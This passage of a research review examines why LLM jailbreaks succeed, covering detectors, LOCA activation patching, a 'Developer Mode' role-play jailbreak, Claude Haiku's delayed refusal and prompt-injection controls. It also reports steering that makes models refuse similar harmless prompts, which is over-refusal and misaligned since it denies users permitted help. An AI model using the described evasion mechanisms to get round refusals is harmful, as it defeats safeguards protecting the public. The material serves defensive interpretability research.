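A detector only has to separate jailbreaks from other prompts, so it can use a feature that has a stable correlation with jailbreaks, even if that feature doesn't cause them to succeed. In the invented model, flagging prompts with T = 1 would catch every role-play jailbreak, even though T has no effect on refusal.

This works as long as attacks, ordinary prompts and the model itself stay similar to those used to build the detector. Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield under such conditions, using 100 jailbreaks that people had shared online and that had succeeded on all five of their models. They calibrated it on 30 of the jailbreaks and tested it on the other 70. Accuracy ranged from 0.79 on Vicuna-13B to 0.88 on Mistral-7B. These are useful results on attacks known to work, but they provide little evidence about new types of attack because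 all the prompts came from one collection.

The correlation can fail when an attack uses a different method or when ordinary users write prompts that resemble attacks. The next table adds three prompts for the invented model, which answers all four. One detector flags prompts with T = 1, and the other flags prompts with s ≥ 1.

| Prompt | h | s | T | T detector | s detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
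| Role-play jailbreak | 2 | 2 | 1 | Flags | Flags |
| Jailbreak that raises s without role-play | 2 | 2 | 0 | Misses | Flags |
| Rewriting attack that hides the harm | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Misses | Misses |
| Harmless request in the role-play template | 0 | 2 | 1 | Flags wrongly | Flags wrongly |

The detector based on s catches a new attack that the T detector misses, because that attack still depends on s. A causal feature is safer in this way, but it misses attacks that work by another mechanism and can still flag harmless prompts. Also requiring h to be at least 1 would correct the false alarm, much as JBShield's toxic condition is meant to do. The detector would still miss the rewriting attack, whose values look harmless on both measures.

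Kirch and colleagues' probes show that this can happen in practice. They predicted jailbreak success well for attack methods they were trained on but often did worse than guessing on a method left out. A feature that merely accompanies success is also easier for an adaptive attacker to get around, because changing it need not weaken the jailbreak.

A defender can recalibrate a detector when the correlation breaks. According to Zhang and colleagues, JBShield needs only about 30 examples of a new attack. But a detector that misses the attack can't supply those examples, so the defender would have to find them another way, such as with a separate check on the model's replies.

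## Experiments that test which features cause a jailbreak to succeed

Researchers can run the necessity test on a real jailbreak by patching chosen features back to their values in the plain request. If the model then refuses, the jailbreak may have succeeded by changing those features.

LOCA, Kumar and Ahuja's method, searches for a small set of features that cause an individual jailbreak to succeed. They explain jailbreaks one at a time because different attacks may work through different features, and the same attack may work differently on a request about violence than on one about hacking. LOCA patches activations with values the model produced on the same request without the jailbreak. Kumar and Ahuja chose patching over steering because a steering vector can push activations out of their normal range, and because there is no principled way to choose which tokens to steer.

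### How LOCA chooses what to patch

Patching requires matching every token of the jailbreak to a token of the plain request, but the two prompts differ in length and wording. The template tokens after the user's message are the same in both prompts, so LOCA matches them directly. For the message, LOCA repeats or skips activations from the plain request to fit the length of the jailbreak. If the plain request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 200, each plain token is matched to 20 consecutive jailbreak tokens, regardless of their meaning.

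LOCA then measures how far the model is from refusing. Let p_P(y) be the probability that the reply to the plain request starts with token y, and p_J(y) the same probability for the jailbreak. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ_y p_P(y) log(p_P(y) / p_J(y))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A patch that lowers it makes the reply to the jailbreak more likely to start the way the refusal did.

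Trying every patch would take too long. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has more than 125,000 features, so a jailbreak of 200 tokens has over 25 million combinations of token and feature. LOCA estimates the effect of each one with a first-order approximation. For token i and an SAE feature with unit direction v, the score is

d(i, v) = (g_iᵀv) × ((h_P,m(i) − h_J,i)ᵀv)

Here g_i is the gradient of KL with respect to the jailbreak's activation h_J,i, and h_P,m(i) is the activation of the matching token in the plain request. The first factor estimates how much KL changes per unit of movement along v, and the second is how far the patch would move the activation in that direction. If KL falls by 0.5 per unit and the plain request's value is 2 units higher than the jailbreak's, the score is −1.

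LOCA takes the token and feature with the most negative score and patches the activation along that direction only:

h′ = h_J − v(vᵀh_J) + v(vᵀh_P)

LOCA then runs the model with this patch applied, recalculates all the scores and chooses the next patch. Recalculating matters when two patches restore the same signal. Suppose KL is 4 and patches A, B and C score −3, −2.8 and −1, but A and B overlap almost completely. Choosing the two best patches at the start would select A and B and leave KL near 1. With recalculation, B's score would be close to zero after A is applied, so LOCA would choose C and bring KL down to about 0.

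### How many patches it takes

Kumar and Ahuja drew their jailbreaks from the collection that Kirch and colleagues built with 35 attack methods. For each model, they kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and gave a harmful answer to the jailbreak. They then applied up to 20 patches at each layer that had an SAE, one layer at a time. The table shows the layers where LOCA restored refusal and the average number of patches it needed there.

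| Model | Eligible pairs | Layers | Average patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | Early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438, of which 140 evaluated | From layer 36 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | By layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 222 | Layer 22 | 10 |

The caption to the main results lists the sample as 50 jailbreaks, so the exact number of pairs used to compute the averages is unclear. On Llama, the rate of restored refusals reached 100% at layer 7. Arditi and colleagues also restored refusal by changing activations, but they changed them at every token, while LOCA changes a few values.

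Two earlier methods, one from Yeo and colleagues and one from Lee, Breck and Arditi (discussed below), generally failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches when adapted to the same task. Both average the gradient over tokens and choose all 20 patches at the start. On Gemma 2, Kumar and Ahuja also found that the full LOCA method did better than a version without recalculation and a version with neither recalculation nor separate gradients for each token.

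The comparison slightly disadvantages the earlier methods, which were designed for stronger interventions on many tokens. It also favours LOCA, which directly minimises a distance between first-token probabilities, because most of the measures depend on the first token. The result still shows that a small number of carefully chosen patches can be enough.

In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly patches tokens in the user's message, but by the middle layers it has shifted towards the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found a refusal signal. LOCA also needs fewer patches in later layers, though this doesn't make the later explanations better. In the extreme case, replacing the last token's entire activation after the final layer would restore the first token of the refusal every time without explaining anything about the jailbreak. Patches at early layers are harder to find but can reveal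 more about how the model came to answer.

### The "Developer Mode" jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja examined one successful jailbreak of Llama in detail. The prompt asks how to acquire firearms illegally, inside a role-play template that tells the model it is in a privileged "Developer Mode". They ran LOCA on this prompt at layers 11 and 3. The table lists the patches in order, with labels based on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features.

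| Layer | Token patched | Change along the feature | What activates the feature | KL afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Template token for the assistant's turn | +1.50 | Harmful requests in a chat | 0.77 |
| 11 | Punctuation in the message | −1.48 | Requests to generate code | 0.04 |
| 3 | Part of the word "fabricating" | −0.79 | Generic text with no clear pattern | 4.03 |
| 3 | Template token for the assistant's turn | −0.39 | Newsletters, cookies and logging in | 2.71 |
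| 3 | Punctuation in the message | −0.87 | Full stops in text about chemical companies | 0.99 |
| 3 | Another punctuation mark | −1.20 | Full stops in text about chemical companies | 0.77 |
| 3 | Template token that ends the message | +0.70 | Generally harmless chat questions | 0.40 |

Refusal returned after the second patch at layer 11 and after the fifth at layer 3.

In the layer 11 experiment, applying both patches restored refusal, but applying only the first did not. Kumar and Ahuja did not test the second patch alone. They conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a refusal feature associated with harmful prompts and made the request resemble a harmless coding task, but this explanation goes beyond the patching results and relies on the features' labels.

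Even the harmful-request feature could represent the decision to refuse as well as the harm in the request, because it is active on the assistant's template token, after the model has read the whole prompt. If so, raising it would restore part of the refusal without showing what had prevented it.

At layer 3, the labels are almost no help. The first feature has no clear pattern, yet Kumar and Ahuja take its presence on "fabricating" as evidence that the model treats making up an answer as harmless. The last patch strengthens a feature labeled as representing harmless questions. That label suggests the patch should make the model more willing to answer, but it completes the set of patches that makes the model refuse. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they have misinterpreted the feature.

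This could happen in several ways. The label describes the texts that activate the feature, which may have little to do with its effect on later layers. The patch was also applied after four others and might have a different effect alone. A third possibility is specific to LOCA, which changes the activation's projection onto the feature's direction, not the feature's value in the SAE. The SAE has so many features in a space of 4,096 dimensions that their directions must overlap. The plain request could therefore have a larger projection because of other features with similar directions, even if the labelled feature was inactive in both prompts.

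So the intervention is evidence that a direction at a particular token, in combination with the other patches, has a causal effect, but not that the concept "harmless questions" causes refusal. The same caution applies to the more plausible labels at layer 11.

### Features upstream of refusal

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, had asked a related question about harmless prompts. They wanted to know which early features in Gemma 2 2B feed into the refusal direction. They measured the last token's projection R onto this direction at layer 15, then computed its gradient with respect to each activation at layer 5. The score for a feature with direction v was

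Σ_i (∂R/∂h_i)ᵀv

A high score means that adding the feature to the prompt's tokens should raise the refusal signal ten layers later.

They applied the method to three harmless questions that Gemma answered: how to plan a hug, how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and how to get a client to pay for a service. Adding one of the top features at the prompt tokens, usually at its maximum recorded activation, could make Gemma refuse. The refusals matched the features. When they added a feature for scams, Gemma replied to the payment question that it would not help to scam people. When they added the refusal direction itself, Gemma refused to explain how to get paid but acknowledged that charging for a service is legitimate.

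This contrast suggests that the scam feature changed how the model represented the question, whereas the refusal direction made it decline more directly. The wording is only weak evidence for this, because a model that has started to refuse may produce a reason that fits, and adding a scam feature could make words about scams more likely. The gradients and steering results are better evidence that the features influence refusal. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on R.

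Lee and colleagues wrote the questions to be close to the border between refusal and compliance, where a small intervention is most likely to succeed, and they chose layer 5 arbitrarily. The questions were not jailbreaks. The results show that certain early features can trigger refusal, but not whether a jailbreak works by suppressing the same features.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found that ablating certain sets of SAE features changes whether Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse. Some of the features had labels about harm or violence, but most had labels about programming or punctuation, much like those in the layer 3 explanation of the "Developer Mode" jailbreak. The labels may be wrong, or the features may carry grammatical information that the model needs to identify a request, and ablation alone can't show which explanation is correct.

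### Late recognition of a harmful request

A jailbreak may also succeed because the model combines the parts of a request too late. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues compute these graphs on a replacement model, which swaps the MLPs for a more interpretable network that approximates their output.

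When a user plainly asks how to make a bomb, features for making things and for bombs activate features for bomb-making. These activate features for harmful requests, which lead to refusal. The jailbreak disguised the word "bomb" so that Haiku had to assemble it. Haiku wrote out the word, began to answer, and refused only in its next sentence.

According to the graph, Haiku assembled the word piece by piece as it wrote, without first representing the whole word. It therefore started its reply without having detected a request for a bomb that it could refuse. After it had written the word, features for bombs were active but features for harmful requests were still weak. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected bombs with the instruction to explain how to make one.

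To test this, they activated a bomb-making feature at the word "bomb", at ten times the value it reached later in the reply. This activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Features for "bomb" in more general contexts raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, at any strength they tried. Both kinds of feature concern bombs, but only the first includes the request to make one, so the difference supports their explanation. However, a tenfold activation is well outside the normal range, and they tested only one jailbreak, which only partly worked.

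Once Haiku had repeated the request in its own words, the bomb-making features rose to about 80% of their level on the plain request, but Haiku still finished the sentence before refusing. The researchers attribute the delay to the pressure to write grammatical, consistent text, which eases at the start of a new sentence. LOCA could not have revealed this part of the explanation because it only covers the first token of the reply.

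Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later analysed a different disguise of the same request, which Haiku refused. They had expected it to refuse for the same reason it refused the plain request, but the graph showed no features specific to making bombs. This suggested that the word "make" hardly mattered, so they replaced it with "detect". Haiku still refused the now harmless question, saying that it would not give advice about creating explosives.

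The two refusals look alike but have different causes. In patching, the researcher restores values from the refused prompt, so using a different refused version of the request could change the explanation of why the jailbreak succeeded.

Chen and Lindsey couldn't identify what caused the second refusal. Much of the input to the harmful-request features came from error nodes, which stand for the part of the computation that the replacement model fails to reproduce. Some features also had misleading descriptions. One seemed to be about making bombs, but a user name containing the letters of the word "bomb" activated it more strongly than a question about how to make one.

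### Controls from research on prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker inserts instructions that conflict with the developer's. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the features behind such attacks, using controls that the LOCA experiments lack. They gave a model the role of a customer service agent, then attacked it with instructions to abandon that role. When the model complied with an attack, they replaced the last prompt token's activation at one layer with the average activation from runs in which the model had resisted.

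In the main model, Qwen3-4B, a linear probe could distinguish attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. But patching had little effect up to layer 18 of 36, and its effect was strongest at layer 24. The model evidently contained information about the attack many layers before changing the last token could change the response.

The most convincing test used prompts that the model resisted on some runs and obeyed on others, so any difference between the two groups of runs couldn't come from the wording. The table shows how often the model resisted after different patches at layer 24.

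| Replacement for the last token's activation | Probability of resisting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Average of resistant runs | 0.93 |
| Resistant run with matching content | 0.87 |
| Average of compliant runs | 0.54 |
| Random vector of the same size | 0.15 |

The resistant average increased resistance, while neither the compliant average nor the random vector did, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. At layers 28 to 32, however, the compliant average began to cause resistance too. For attacks hidden in retrieved documents, the resistant average changed the response in 43.3% of cases, but a random vector did so equally often, so this rate is not evidence that the resistant average had a specific effect.

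Wen and colleagues describe layer 24 as a point where an intervention can change the model's decision, not as the place where the model first computes it. Because they patch the last token, the effect probably appears at a later layer than it otherwise would. In early layers, the information about the attack is still at the attack's own tokens, and later layers can copy it to the last token even after that token has been patched. LOCA can patch any token, which may be why it could restore refusal as early as layer 3 in Llama. The two results don't conflict, because activations at different tokens can matter at different depths.

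### Restoring something the jailbreak never changed

LOCA can only select a feature whose projection differs between the two matched tokens. Because of how it matches tokens, it can still select features that influence refusal but play no part in the jailbreak.

Suppose a model adds up a harm signal over all tokens, subtracts a suppression signal, and refuses if the result is at least 1. In a plain request, one token has a harm signal of 2 and the suppression signal is 0, so the model refuses. A jailbreak keeps this token and its signal, adds role-play text with no harm signal, and raises the suppression signal to 2. The result is now 2 − 2 = 0, so the model answers.

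LOCA might match the harmful token of the plain request with a role-play token. It would find a difference of 2 in the harm signal and could copy this value across. The total would become 4 − 2 = 2, and the model would refuse. The resulting explanation would be that the jailbreak had reduced the harm signal, although it had only raised s.

As a check, Kumar and Ahuja matched message tokens at random, and LOCA worked about as well as before. They suggest that most tokens in the plain request share a "safety" subspace, so a value from any of them will work. If so, some patches may work by spreading the plain request's harm signal to parts of the jailbreak that lacked it.

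For wrapper attacks, researchers could avoid this by patching only the template tokens and the request's own tokens, which appear in both prompts. CC-Delta already compares the request's tokens in this way. The restriction would miss any effect that exists only at the wrapper's tokens, but the jailbreak would have caused any difference found at a matched token.

A second check would reverse the experiment by giving the plain request the jailbreak's values for the selected features. This would test whether those values are enough to make the model answer, but the result would also depend on how tokens are matched. In the example, copying s into the plain request would make the model answer. Copying the harm signal would change nothing if the two harmful tokens were matched with each other. If the plain request's harmful token were instead matched with a role-play token, the signal would fall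 from 2 to 0 and the model would also answer. Kumar and Ahuja do not report a reverse test or patches with values from a harmless request, which would play the same role as Wen and colleagues' compliant average.

### Several explanations for one jailbreak

The layer 3 and layer 11 explanations of the "Developer Mode" jailbreak share no features. Both can be correct, since changes at layer 3 may affect features at layer 11, but the experiment doesn't show that this happens here. A researcher could test it by applying the layer 3 patches and checking whether the two layer 11 features change in the expected directions.

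Other sets of patches at the same layer may also work. LOCA finds one set by adding the patch that looks best at each step, and never checks whether an earlier patch has become unnecessary. Fewer than its six to eight patches might therefore be enough, and a different first patch could lead to a different explanation.

Errors in the first-order approximation also affect this search. In a test on 28,000 patches in Llama, predicted and actual changes in KL had a correlation of 0.81, and the errors were largest at layer 3. A bad prediction can make LOCA overlook a better patch, but it cannot make an ineffective patch look effective, because LOCA runs the model after each patch. The search is also limited to directions that the SAE contains.

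Redundancy can also hide a feature's role in an ablation test, as in the earlier example with two suppression signals. Prakash and colleagues found that when they suppressed some features, others that had been inactive became active and took over part of their role in refusal. Arditi reports a similar result from older experiments on Llama-2-7B. The team found attention heads that could induce refusal, but the model still refused harmful requests after they ablated those heads.

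Patches can also create combinations of activations that no prompt would produce. Each value LOCA restores comes from a real run, but the other values come from the jailbreak run. If neighbouring features normally rise and fall together, changing only one could have an effect other than undoing what the jailbreak did. Using fewer and smaller patches reduces this risk without removing it.

### Refusal beyond the first token

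In most of the LOCA experiments, the model counts as refusing if its most likely first token matches the first token of its original refusal. This test takes little compute but is sometimes wrong. The responses to 10% of successful jailbreaks on Llama and 5.5% on Gemma 2 already began with the same word as the refusal of the plain request.

In one example, the model first wrote a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. In another, the refusal and the jailbroken reply both began with "I", but in the jailbroken reply it was a Roman numeral. Because the first tokens already match in such cases, LOCA has almost nothing to correct, and the measure counts the jailbroken replies as refusals. Kumar and Ahuja found that the problem was concentrated in a few attack methods, so researchers can largely predict where it will occur.

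They also generated full replies to 50 Llama jailbreaks after applying 20 patches and had a classifier judge them. LOCA left fewer successful jailbreaks than the two earlier methods at every layer. This supports the main comparison, but the test used 20 patches, while six to eight were enough to change the first token. Short explanations would be more convincing if the full reply remained a refusal after only six to eight patches.

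### Refusal of similar harmless prompts

An intervention can produce a complete, coherent refusal by making the model refuse almost any similar prompt. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested steering methods for this problem in *PatchBench*. They started with 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each, they generated 19 harmful variants and ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words.

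The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Constant steering adds the refusal direction to the activations on every prompt, and conditional steering adds it only when the activations match a chosen pattern. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength according to a harmfulness signal, and AlphaSteer learns a steering rule meant to leave harmless prompts alone.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | MMLU |
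|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Constant steering | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| Conditional steering | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

Conditional steering hardly changed the MMLU score, but the model stopped answering about a quarter of the similar harmless prompts. AlphaSteer's mistakes on Llama mostly involved prompts with the same structure, so it seems to have responded more to the form of a request than to its alarming words. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since on Qwen2.5-3B AlphaSteer refused 92.5% of harmful prompts and still answered 94.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 98.6% without steering.

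Canesse and colleagues did not test LOCA, whose patches apply to one prompt at a time. A researcher could still run a similar test by putting a harmless request into the same jailbreak template and changing the selected features by the same amounts. If the model refused this prompt too, the changes would be increasing refusal in general, and their success on the original jailbreak would be little evidence of why it had worked.
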